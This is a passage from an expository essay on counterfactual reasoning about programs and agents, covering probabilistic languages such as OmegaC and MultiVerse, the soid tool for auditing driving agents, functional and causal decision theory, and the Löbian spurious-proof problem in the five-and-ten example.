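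As with the earlier coin and switch, no experiment on X can distinguish the two. A programmer who only wants the right frequencies has no reason to prefer either, but an evaluator who asks about a recorded case gets a different answer from each.

In *MultiVerse*, Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) discuss a related mistake with unnamed random numbers. Let X and Z be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Y be their sum plus normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. We observe Y = 1.23 and ask what Y would have been if Z had been −2.52. If the noise is a separate variable, the observation raises the expected value of X by a sixth of 1.23 and that of the noise by four sixths. Both increases carry over to the changed run, so the expected value of Y is −2.52 + 5/6 × 1.23, or about −1.50.

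Programmers often write Y as a single draw from a normal distribution centred on X + Z. This gives the same answers to ordinary questions about X and Z, but it hides the noise inside the draw. The changed run therefore draws the noise again, and the expected value of Y becomes −2.52 + 1/6 × 1.23, or about −2.32, which is the answer for a second measurement with new noise. To get the counterfactual, a program has to represent every source of randomness as its own variable.

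### Values without a name

OmegaC's `do` operator works on names, so it can't change a value that has no name. In the expression 2 × (x + 2), for instance, it can change x but not x + 2. It also can't reach a variable inside a function from outside that function. In both cases, someone has to rewrite the program first.

Tavares and colleagues do this in a model of a diabetic patient's blood sugar. They wanted to know whether the patient would have avoided dangerously low blood sugar by eating more at a certain time, but the patient's state at each step is internal to the function that simulates the day. So they added a function, τ, that returns the state unchanged. An intervention can replace τ with a function that adds food at the chosen time.

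Someone evaluating another person's agent may face the same problem. If the agent's program computes its route in the middle of a longer expression, there is nothing called "policy" to replace. The evaluator could instead edit the code, which can change values that have no name. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019) treats an intervention as any procedure that edits a program's code, but leaves open whether this approach works for counterfactuals. The random draws in the edited program would still have to match those in the original.

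Some changes are possible but meaningless. For example, a program that assumes a variable is positive may fail or produce nonsense if an intervention makes it negative. In the earlier version, Tavares and colleagues suggest removing the do operator by hand-copying, then checking that the resulting program meets the same correctness conditions as any other. For the van, one condition might be that every policy returns a road on the map.

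### Sampling both runs in Python

Perov and colleagues built MultiVerse to answer counterfactual questions about programs in Python, a language that isn't lazy. It works by importance sampling. The program first runs without the change, drawing random numbers and giving each run a weight w_i according to how well it fits the evidence. It then runs again with the change, reusing every random number that doesn't depend on it. If s′_i is the changed version of run i, the expected value of a result f is

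Σ f(s′_i) w_i / Σ w_i

This is Pearl's three-step procedure with a collection of weighted runs in place of the updated probability distribution.

Most random runs don't match the evidence, so their weights are zero. MultiVerse avoids much of this waste by calculating the noise from the observed value. If Y is X + Z plus noise and we observe Y, it draws X and Z, sets the noise to Y − X − Z, and weights the run by how probable that noise is. In the example above, 1,000 runs with this method were equivalent to about 885 independent samples. In Pyro, an established probabilistic language, 1,000 runs were equivalent to about 15 independent samples without such a method and 823 with one.

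Perov and colleagues also tested both systems on 1,000 random causal models with known answers. With 5,000 samples, a version of MultiVerse that computes only the variables it needs had an average error of 0.0054, compared with 0.0072 for Pyro. MultiVerse was about 14 times faster per sample, after adjusting for its use of 16 processor cores to Pyro's one. The researchers note that Pyro could adopt the same improvements. The models were small and had a fixed structure, so the test doesn't cover programs whose branches change.

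For such programs, MultiVerse requires more from the user. By default, it labels the random draws by their order and assumes that every run makes the same number of draws. If the program has branches that make different draws, the user has to name the draws. The user also has to list which variables each random variable depends on, because Python makes these dependencies hard to track automatically. If a change leads the program into a new branch, MultiVerse samples the draws there afresh.

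A second copy of the program is sometimes unnecessary. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) gives a method for ProbLog, the logic language for which Kiesel and colleagues used a twin. The method fixes the changed variables, passes their new values to the rules that depend on them, and then needs only an ordinary probability calculation. The paper reports that this is much faster than earlier methods for ProbLog.

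### Declaring in advance what may change

In *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Stein and colleagues see OmegaC's unusual order of evaluation and its "dynamic scoping" as drawbacks of its design. Under dynamic scoping, the meaning of a name in an expression depends on where the program uses the expression as well as where the programmer wrote it. This makes it harder to understand one part of a program without reading the rest.

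They prefer the approach of ChiRho, a causal language built on Pyro, and reproduce its core in Haskell, a strictly typed language. A programmer marks intervention points, the places where interventions are allowed. Each point has a type, so nobody can set a yes-or-no variable to a number. The type of the whole model shows which interventions it accepts.

Their example is a car that starts if it has fuel and a charged battery. It has fuel with probability 0.8 and a charged battery with probability 0.9. The car didn't start this morning, and we ask whether it would have started if someone had refuelled it the night before. It would have if the battery was charged. Given that the car didn't start, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.72) = 9/14, or about 0.64.

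The model has one intervention point, for the fuel. An intervention there splits the fuel variable into a "multi-value", which holds one value for the actual world and another for the changed world. The battery has a single value that both worlds share. When the program combines the fuel and the battery to determine whether the car starts, the result also has two values. Only the fuel and the values that depend on it are duplicated, as in the van's twin network after merging. With two interventions, a value that depends on both can have up to four versions.

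In OmegaC, an evaluator can change any named variable in scope, even one the model's author never thought of changing. Intervention points require the author to foresee the question, but they also let the author specify which changes make sense. For example, a model of the van could have an intervention point for the policy and none for the forecast's track record.

### Asking a decision program about other inputs

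The languages described so far simulate an agent and its surroundings together. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, examine only the agent's program and ask what it would have decided on other inputs. Their tool, soid, is for investigators who have the program's code and a log of what it did.

Soid uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs. When the program reaches an "if", the tool follows every branch that some input could lead to and records the condition for each. The result is a logical formula Π that describes all the decisions the program can make on the inputs in question. Let φ describe those inputs, leaving out the recorded one, and let β describe a decision. The investigator can then ask two kinds of question:

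- Would the program have done β? This is true if every input that satisfies φ leads to β.
- Might the program have done β? This is true if at least one such input does.

A theorem prover called an SMT solver gives the answer, usually with an example. If we ask whether program A would take the pass under every forecast, the solver finds that it would not and returns the forecast "storm" as a counterexample. Running the program on both forecasts would show the same thing, but a car's sensors have too many possible readings to try one by one.

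Judson and colleagues tested soid on three simulated self-driving cars with the same code but different training. Training rewarded the standard car for speed and penalized it heavily for crashes, rewarded the impatient car only for speed, and gave the "pathological" car large rewards for crashing. In the recorded case, another car had its right turn signal on but went straight, and the agent's car entered the intersection without the right of way and hit the other car. All three agents made the same decision on these inputs, so the record alone can't show which of them was driving.

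| Inputs considered | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | moves | moves | moves |
| Any turn signal | might stay | always moves | always moves |
| Any turn signal, and a range of positions for the other car | might stay | always moves | might stay |

The investigator can tell the three cars apart by their answers. The standard car took the turn signal into account, and the impatient one ignored everything in the test. The pathological car ignored the signal but sometimes waited, depending on where the other car was. This fits an agent that waits for a chance to crash, but the answers cover only its decisions, and the investigator has to judge what those imply about its purpose.

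Each question about turn signals took about eight seconds to answer, and the program had three possible paths. Allowing a range of positions raised the number of paths to 19 and the time to between 139 and 280 seconds. These times are for a simple intersection and a small decision model, so a real car's software could take far longer.

Soid requires a deterministic program, and the investigator sets a time limit for the decision so that the symbolic execution ends. Soid has no model of the surroundings, which stay fixed while the program decides. It can therefore show that the standard car might have stayed where it was, but it can't show whether the other car would then have passed safely. That would require a simulation like the one in the OmegaC crash study, with the car's own code as the driver function.

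In exchange, soid's answers cover the code that actually runs, including its bugs, and each one describes what the unmodified program does on some input. But an investigator can't use soid to ask what would have followed from another decision on the recorded input. If the investigator asks whether the car might have stayed still on exactly that input, the solver can only return "no", because the program is deterministic.

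## What to change in the agent: one output, the function or the source code

To get any answer but "no" about the recorded input, we have to suppose that the program's output on that one run, the function it computes, or its source code was different. The choice made no difference in the van example because program A ran in only one place. It matters when something else also runs A or depends on what A computes.

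### A depot that runs the same program

Suppose the valley has a depot with a crew that can clear traffic jams. Every morning, the depot runs program A on the same forecast as the van. If its run returns "valley", the crew clears any jam before the van gets there. If it returns "pass", the crew stays indoors. Let D be the route that the depot's run returns, and let K be 1 if there is still a jam when the van would arrive. The storm, the forecast and the original jam J have the same equations as before, and the rest of the model is

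R ← π_A(F), D ← π_A(F)

K ← 1 if J = 1 and D = pass, otherwise 0

L ← late(R, S, K)

When the forecast is for a storm, the van takes the valley road, which the crew has cleared, and arrives on time. When the forecast is for clear weather, the van takes the pass and is late only if there is a storm. Program A's probability of being late is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, compared with 0.155 without the depot.

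Now suppose the van was late this morning. We can infer that there was a storm, the forecast said clear, the van took the pass and the crew stayed indoors. This is the same evidence as when the dispatcher knew the forecast and the route, so the probability of a jam is again 0.25. We want to know whether the van would have been late if the policy had been to always take the valley.

An output change replaces only the result of the van's run, so the intervention is R* ← valley. The depot's run still returned "pass", so any jam is still there, and the van would have been late with probability 0.25.

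A function change replaces π_A with the new policy at every call. R* and D* are then both "valley", the crew clears any jam, and the van would certainly have been on time. In OmegaC, a function change means changing a `policy` that both runs use, rather than changing `route`.

A source change replaces the text of the van's program. To represent it, we need a variable C for the file in the van, a variable G for the file at the depot, and an operation run(C, F) that gives the result of running file C on forecast F:

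R ← run(C, F), D ← run(G, F)

Let B be a program that always returns "valley". We put B in the van and do not change the equation for G. If the depot copies the van's file every morning, that equation is G ← C, so the depot runs B too. If the depot's staff wrote their own program equivalent to the van's original one, G does not depend on C, and their program still returns "pass" for a clear forecast.

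| What we change | Van's run | Depot's run | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| the output of the van's run | valley | pass | 0.25 |
| the function at every call | valley | valley | 0 |
| the van's source code, which the depot copies | valley | valley | 0 |
| the van's source code, when the depot wrote its own | valley | pass | 0.25 |

The choice also changes which policy looks better over all mornings. If we change only the van's output, the crew stays indoors whenever the forecast says clear, which happens with probability 0.62. A van that always takes the valley is then late with probability 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, which is worse than program A's 0.06. If we change the function, a van that always takes the valley is never late.

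A dispatcher who wonders whether they should have phoned the driver that morning needs the output change, because the call would not have affected the depot. A dispatcher who wonders whether they should have installed different software in the van needs the source change, and has to specify when the software would have been installed. If the dispatcher had replaced the file after the depot copied it, the depot would still have run A, and the chance of being late would again be 0.25. If the depot wrote its own program, no single event corresponds to the function change, because someone would have had to replace both programs.

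### Changing the result of one run

Decision theorists disagree in a similar way about what an agent should suppose when it compares its options. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action would cause, which amounts to an output change. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a formula for this. With W for how good the result is, R for the action and O for what the agent has observed, the agent picks the action r with the highest value of

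E[W | do(R = r), O = o]

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, object to this rule with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one deterministic program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so both copies defect and get 1. The calculation allows for a payoff of 3, which is possible only if two identical programs return different results for the same input. Changing the output in the van has the same feature, because A then returns "valley" in the van and "pass" at the depot for the same forecast.

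A causal decision theorist can reply that this combination is physically possible, since a fault in the van's computer would produce it. Defecting also gains 1 whatever the other copy does, and many decision theorists accept defection for that reason. Changing one output is the right way to model a fault or an override, but not to model new software if other things in the world copy that software.

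Even a single output can be hard to locate. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of the world would contain transistors instead of a variable called "the action", and that an agent may run on several machines at once. If the van had two computers that both ran A, and drove off only when their outputs matched, changing the output of one would leave the van in the yard.

### Changing the function everywhere

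Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results. The agent should ask, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They contrast this with asking what would happen if the agent used another process, which would be a change to its source code.

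In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If one of them supposes that this reasoning leads to defection, she has to suppose it for both. She is then choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two people to calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can expect the other to show it too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence", meaning that both calculators depend on the function they compute. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), also hold that programs that compute the same function have the same results for logical reasons, even in hypothetical cases.

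Many things correlate with an agent's action without computing its decision. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also causes lung cancer. Of the people with the lesion, 99% get lung cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent using evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on it, so it avoids smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. An agent using functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision.

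The storm is like the lesion. The van takes the valley only when the forecast says storm, so conditioning on that route raises the probability of a storm from 0.30 to 0.63. Changing the function leaves it at 0.30. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* orders the three theories by how much of the world they change when evaluating each option. Evidential decision theory changes the most, followed by functional decision theory and then causal decision theory.

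### Drawing the function as a variable

Soares and Fallenstein propose calculating the results of a function change with a "logical graph" in which the algorithm has its own node, A(). Arrows lead from A() to both players' actions, and from the actions to the payoff. We set A() to "cooperate" or "defect" and follow the arrows, as in a causal graph. In their longer paper, they set the node to a whole policy. For the depot, one node for π_A would have arrows to both R and D.

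Such a graph can also represent imperfect copies. In one of their examples, the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Setting A() to "cooperate" gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

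MacDermott and colleagues use "mechanised" graphs, which have two layers. Every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its other causes. The mechanism variable for an action is the agent's decision rule, written R̃. Functional decision theory then picks the rule r̃ with the highest value of

E[W | do(R̃ = r̃)]

If an agent and its twin compile the same source code, intervening on the agent's rule can mean two things. We could change the result of compiling the code on the agent's machine, which leaves the twin unchanged, or change how the code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the graph for the second meaning "logical-causal" because it has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, even though neither physically influences the other.

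They compare six theories on the twin prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent can also take a second box containing $1,000. In the transparent version, the agent can see whether the first box is full, and the predictor filled it if she predicted that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full.

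| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb | Transparent version | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | that it learns of its action | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| causal | another action, physical graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| updateful functional | another action, logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| updateless evidential | that it learns of its rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
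| updateless causal | another rule, physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | another rule, logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

"Updateless" means the agent chooses a whole rule without conditioning on what it has observed. Under updateless causal decision theory, the agent supposes a different rule for itself only. This is enough in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction physically depends on the agent's rule, just as the depot's run depends on the van's file when the depot copies it. It is not enough against a twin, because the agent's rule does not affect the twin's. The depot that wrote its own program is in the twin's position, so replacing the van's entire policy still leaves the crew indoors.

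MacDermott and colleagues also consider how an agent could learn the results of each change. For a change to its action, it could look at a randomised trial on similar agents, provided no predictor could foresee the assignments. For a logical intervention, they say nobody yet knows how to do this, even in principle.

The depot is an easier case because we could install B in both places on randomly chosen mornings and count how often the van is late. But we can do this only because we know about both programs and can replace them. If a clerk at the depot worked out A's answer by hand, there would be no program there to replace.

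As a substitute, MacDermott and colleagues suggest conditioning on the decision rule, which requires only records of how agents with each rule have fared. This brings back the problem with past tax policies, because towns whose vans always take the valley may simply have less traffic.

### When the change alters what the agent sees

A function change can alter the agent's own observations. Suppose an agent in the transparent version saw a full box, took only that box and received $1,000,000, and we want to know whether a policy of taking both would have been better. An output change gives $1,001,000, because the box was already full. For a function change, we first infer from the record that the predictor made no mistake. She would therefore have foreseen the agent taking both boxes and would have left the box empty. The agent would then have seen an empty box, so we also need its policy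 for that case. If it takes both boxes, it gets $1,000.

The policies also rank differently on average under the two changes. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that takes both boxes can expect $11,000, and one that has committed to leaving the $1,000 behind when the first box is full can expect $990,010.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a case in which this reasoning looks much less attractive. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, since an agent with that rule would almost certainly have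 found no bomb in it. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows for certain what each action leads to should choose the one with the better result.

The two results are compatible for someone evaluating a record of this case. If the agent took the right-hand box, a different policy would have saved it $100, but switching to the left-hand box at the last moment would have been fatal. The disagreement is over which of these facts the agent should act on once it has seen the bomb.

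Some predictions make the counterfactual undefined. Suppose the depot predicts the van's actual route, and the van can see whether the crew is at work. If the van takes the valley only when the crew is absent, it falsifies every prediction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such cases by letting predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of its decision. For example, the depot could predict what the van would do if it saw no crew, which is defined under every policy.

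### Finding the other runs

Changing the function requires knowing which other processes compute it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to recognise the agent's algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it computes π_A. For any program P, we can write another program that runs P, ignores its result and then does the same as A. This new program computes π_A if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that could tell which programs compute π_A could also solve the halting problem.

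This result limits what we can find out, but the question still has an answer, because a given program in a given language either computes π_A or doesn't. Many particular cases are also solvable. The van's program has only two possible inputs, so if we know a time limit for the depot's program, we can run it on both forecasts and compare the outputs. When there are too many inputs for this, symbolic execution can search for one on which the programs differ. If we remain unsure, we can assign a probability q to the depot's program being equivalent to A. The chance of being late after the function change is then 0.25 × (1 − q), as long as the depot's program returned "pass" on the recorded morning whether or not it is equivalent.

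Programs that only partly match are harder to handle. Suppose we know that the forecast said clear, and the depot's program agrees with A on that forecast but differs on the storm forecast. It computes a different function, so a function change doesn't affect it, and the chance of being late is 0.25. If we correct the one line that handles storms, the chance drops to 0, even though that line did not run that morning. MacAskill objects to jumps of this kind. He imagines a simple physical process that gradually becomes more like a predictor, and argues that no tiny change along the way should change what an agent ought to do.

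In the paper that MacAskill criticises, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. The example of the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time shows how to calculate with a weakened dependence, but that example specifies how the opponent's choice relates to the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein admit that they have no general account of how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms that never refer to it, such as the algorithm of an agent that has a rough model of the first agent.

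MacAskill also points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or might rely on the agent's past behaviour. A function change doesn't affect the prediction based on nationality, but it can affect the one based on past behaviour, because the same function may have produced that behaviour. For example, if the depot's crew had learnt from experience that the van takes the pass on clear mornings, changing the function at every call would have changed that experience.

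### Whether there is a fact to find

MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The second calculator computes the negative of each sum if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same sums as the first if people where it was made use the sign for positive numbers. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that it is indeterminate whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, so it is also indeterminate what functional decision theory recommends.

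The choice of description doesn't matter for the calculators. Under either description, if 6288 + 1048 had another value, the first calculator would show that value and the second would show it with a minus sign. Similarly, if the depot's program printed "pass" for valley and the crew knew to read the output backwards, the crew would clear the same jams. A graph only has to specify how each physical result depends on π_A, so we don't have to settle which programs count as the same.

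MacAskill gives a second example that this reply does not cover. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the steps of the computation. If the mapping can be chosen freely enough, a single process carries out many computations at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too, even though the economy is irrelevant to the choice.

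We could restrict the mappings by requiring them to match on inputs that never came up and to use the meanings that designers gave to the inputs and outputs. The depot's program meets both conditions, and the economy almost certainly fails the second. These restrictions work well for software with a documented interface but help much less with a human predictor, because nobody has documented what her thoughts stand for.

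### Giving the agent another program

Some of the difficulty comes from keeping the function the same while changing its output. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two meanings of "the agent's algorithm". It can mean the particular function the agent in fact uses, which could not have had another output, or whichever function the agent uses in the imagined situation. With the second meaning, supposing that "the agent's algorithm" picked the valley only requires the agent to have used a different function, which is possible.

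According to Kocurek, the second meaning is arguably enough for the recommendations Yudkowsky and Soares want, and it suits people, who rarely know which function they use. It does not suit an agent that is certain of its source code and would stay certain whatever its output. The robot that read its own code "A" may be in this position. To imagine another action without contradiction, it has to accept that the text of its code would have been different.

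One of OmegaC's authors has proposed making a small change to the source code, so that in the imagined world the robot runs A′, a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. He regards this as the general form of what a twin network does. The supposition involves no contradiction because A and A′ are different programs. For the van, A′ could return "valley" on the recorded morning and do the same as A on every other morning.

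We still have to decide how A′ recognises the situation. If it checks the date, and the depot ran its copy the evening before, that run returns "pass" and the crew stays indoors. If it checks only for a clear forecast, the van's route changes on many other mornings. A cautious depot might also refuse to act on any file that contains a special case for one morning. The van would then be late with probability 0.25 under A′ and 0 under the plain program B, although both send it through the valley that morning.

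Jessica Taylor, who told the story of the robot, proposes more generally that a different policy requires different source code, because a program that always halts can implement only one policy. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, its policy would have been different, so it would have read something other than "A". Taylor concludes that the original question is mistaken, because it changes the robot's action but keeps the code that the robot saw. She describes A′ as the version of her proposal that changes the code as little as possible.

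On this view, what the robot reads early on depends on what its policy would have it do later. Taylor notes that this breaks the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions. We can draw the dependence without an arrow back in time, because the file exists before the robot reads it or acts, and changing the file changes both the reading and the action. Taylor also expects the proposal to avoid spurious proofs, since a proof about what A returns doesn't apply to a robot with other code.

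One objection is that many programs would have returned Y, and the question doesn't specify which one we mean. Taylor concedes this, but says that the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. It makes none for the depot that runs a copy of the van's file, because the crew clears the jam for every program that returns "valley". The choice does matter for the cautious depot, where we can only give a range from 0 to 0.25 without further assumptions.

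Another objection is that the program's origin would have to be different too. If the robot has program B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this and expects the differences to go back to something like different random events or starting conditions of the universe.

### Worlds that contain the other program

Abram Demski worries that worlds where the agent runs a different program may also differ from the real one in other ways. Suppose an agent has to go left or right many times, and going left has always yielded 10 and going right 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. The most likely worlds with such a program may be very unlike the real one, and going right might yield 100 in them. If the agent went right for that reason, it would get 5.

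Demski sketches how the mistake could keep recurring. For each number N, he considers a program that works like the agent's but goes right whenever it has had at least N turns and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds with such programs give far more reward than the real one ever does, the agent can expect to find one of these better worlds by about N = 10. Whenever the agent has gone right less than 10% of the time, it has a reason to copy that world's program and go right again, so it never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski acknowledges that the argument is loose.

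Taylor replies that holding the source code fixed has even stranger results. If an agent that seems to maximise a certain reward goes right, then either right is the best choice after all, the agent maximises something else, or it doesn't maximise anything. Holding the code of a pure maximiser fixed leaves only the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to believe. She grants that worlds where the other explanations hold may be odd in a harmful way. She also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, because the agent treats its policy as evidence of what kind of agent it is. Demski came to find the proposal more plausible, but still expected it to fail on his example.

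How serious the problem is depends on how we introduce the other program. Suppose programmers install A in vans that cross busy valleys, and B only where jams occur on 5% of mornings. If we condition on our van having B, the most likely world is one with a quiet valley, where the chance of being late is 0.05. Demski's objection applies to this method. If we instead intervene by replacing the file in our van with B, the traffic stays the same and the programmers need not have done anything differently. The chance of being late is then 0.25, provided the depot has its own program.

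The resulting world has an inconsistent history, in which the programmers wrote A and the van contains B with no explanation. A dispatcher can accept this, because people do replace files. But Taylor wants a world that stays consistent however far the robot reasons about it. A robot that has seen records of its programmers writing A can't suppose that it contains B without also choosing a point in the past where things went differently. The result can depend on that point. In the van example, it depended on whether we replaced the van's file before or after the depot copied it.

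## How a program's fixed output leads to contradiction

If we keep the robot's source code fixed and suppose only that its output is different, we don't have to explain where another program came from, but anyone can refute what we suppose. Program A returns "pass" when the forecast is "clear", and a step-by-step record of the run proves it. We can code programs and their steps as numbers, so we can turn any such record into a formal proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

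Now add the supposition that A returned "valley" on the same input:

1. A(clear) = pass, from running A.
2. A(clear) = valley, by supposition.
3. pass = valley, from lines 1 and 2.
4. pass ≠ valley, since they are different roads.
5. Either pass = valley or the van was late. This follows from line 3, because an "or" needs only one true part.
6. The van was late, from lines 4 and 5.

If we write "the van was on time" in line 5, we can derive that statement in line 6 instead. We can derive any other statement the same way, a result logicians call the principle of explosion. An evaluator who adds the supposition to everything already known can therefore prove every answer to the question.

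Writing the supposition as a conditional doesn't help. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. "If A(clear) = valley, the van was late" and "if A(clear) = valley, the van was on time" are therefore both provable, so we can't use either to determine whether choosing the valley would have made the van late.

### Deleting the equation, and what can bring the fact back

In the van's model, the value "pass" comes from a single line, R ← π_A(F). The intervention do(R = valley) deletes this line before adding the new value. We can still prove that A returns "pass" for a clear forecast, but nothing in the changed model connects R to A, so line 3 has no counterpart. No other contradiction can arise in the changed model, because its equations have a solution for every setting of the background variables, and statements that can all be true together can't imply a contradiction.

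This works only if the deleted line was the model's only route to the fact. Suppose the van also carries an auditor, a component that reads the text of A, works out what A returns for the day's forecast, and writes the result M in a log:

M ← run(A, F)

If we change only R, the log entry is still "pass" while the van drives through the valley. This mismatch is odd but not contradictory, like the one between the van and the depot. But an engineer may have added R = M to the model because it held every morning. The changed model then contains R = valley, M = pass and R = M, which can't all be true. R = M held only because of the equation we deleted, so we should have deleted R = M too.

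A function change works less well for the auditor. It sets A's result for "clear" to "valley" wherever A runs, including inside the auditor. But the auditor runs A's text one instruction at a time and reaches the one that returns "pass". For M to be "valley", some step has to go wrong, and the function change does not specify which. A model that describes every step of the auditor implies both values of M. An auditor that searches for a proof instead of running A causes the same problem, because the proof that A returns "pass" is a finite text that still exists and still passes a proof checker when we suppose a different output.

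Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a program would violate if it returned something other than its actual output, and nobody has a general answer. Changing the program's source code avoids the question because the auditor is then examining different code.

### An agent that decides by proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent design they call proof-based UDT, after updateless decision theory. The agent has the source code of its own program, A, and of a program U that describes the world and returns a payoff. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff.

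This approach doesn't require anyone to find the other runs of A in advance. If U contains a copy of A in another programming language, a proof can establish that it is a copy and what follows from that. In one example, a researcher has read the agent's code and will release a damaging virus only if the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. An agent that refuses after the release loses $150 million. The researcher's prediction depends on A, so there is a proof that if A refuses, the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses.

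The same design can fail at a far easier choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. *Embedded Agency* states it as two programs, given here with small changes to the notation:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    spend some time searching for a proof of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and
         if A() = 10 then U() = y"
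        for x and y among 0, 5 and 10
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own text and the other's through a standard technique called quining. The agent searches for a proof that taking five dollars is better than taking ten, and takes the five if it finds one. Ten dollars is more than five, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. But if the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the five.

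### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states that, for any statement P,

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only when it also proves P. If P is "0 = 1", for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Gödel had already shown that PA can't prove this unless it is inconsistent.

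The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "if G is provable, then P". Gödel's methods give a way to construct such sentences. Assume that PA proves □P → P, and reason inside PA:

1. Suppose G is provable. PA can then also prove that G is provable, by checking the proof.
2. G states that if G is provable, then P. So P is provable as well.
3. By the assumption, P is true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if G is provable, then P. That is G itself, so we have now proved G.
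5. Since G is provable, P follows.

### How the agent proves that ten pays nothing

Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent can reason about its own program as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The search then finds a proof of a statement of the right form with x > y, since P has x = 5 and y = 0.
3. By the text of A, the agent returns 5.
4. By the text of U, the payoff is 5, so the first half of P is true.
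5. The agent does not return 10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" has a false first part and counts as true.
6. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The search therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the five. The proof is valid, and PA proves nothing false. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof spurious because the claim that taking the ten pays nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take it, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof.

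Löb's theorem implies that P has a proof, so the agent takes the five. Letting the agent think for longer therefore makes this mistake more certain. Without the theorem, it would also seem consistent for P to have no proof and for the agent to take the ten.

### What the proof search has to be like

The argument works only if the agent searches long enough to find the proof. The usual form of Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but the agent eventually stops searching. A version for proofs of limited length applies when the limit is large enough. With a very small limit, the agent finds nothing and takes the ten by default.

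*Embedded Agency* acknowledges that the program above is also lopsided, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. A more natural agent would look for any proof about both payoffs and take the action with the higher proven payoff. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs can be proved from U in a few lines.

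*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA can prove a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove for that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. To get from "there is a proof that the ten pays 0" to "the agent will use that proof", the Löbian argument requires the agent to know that it tests 0 before any other payoff for the ten. If the step were valid without this knowledge, the same argument would show that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

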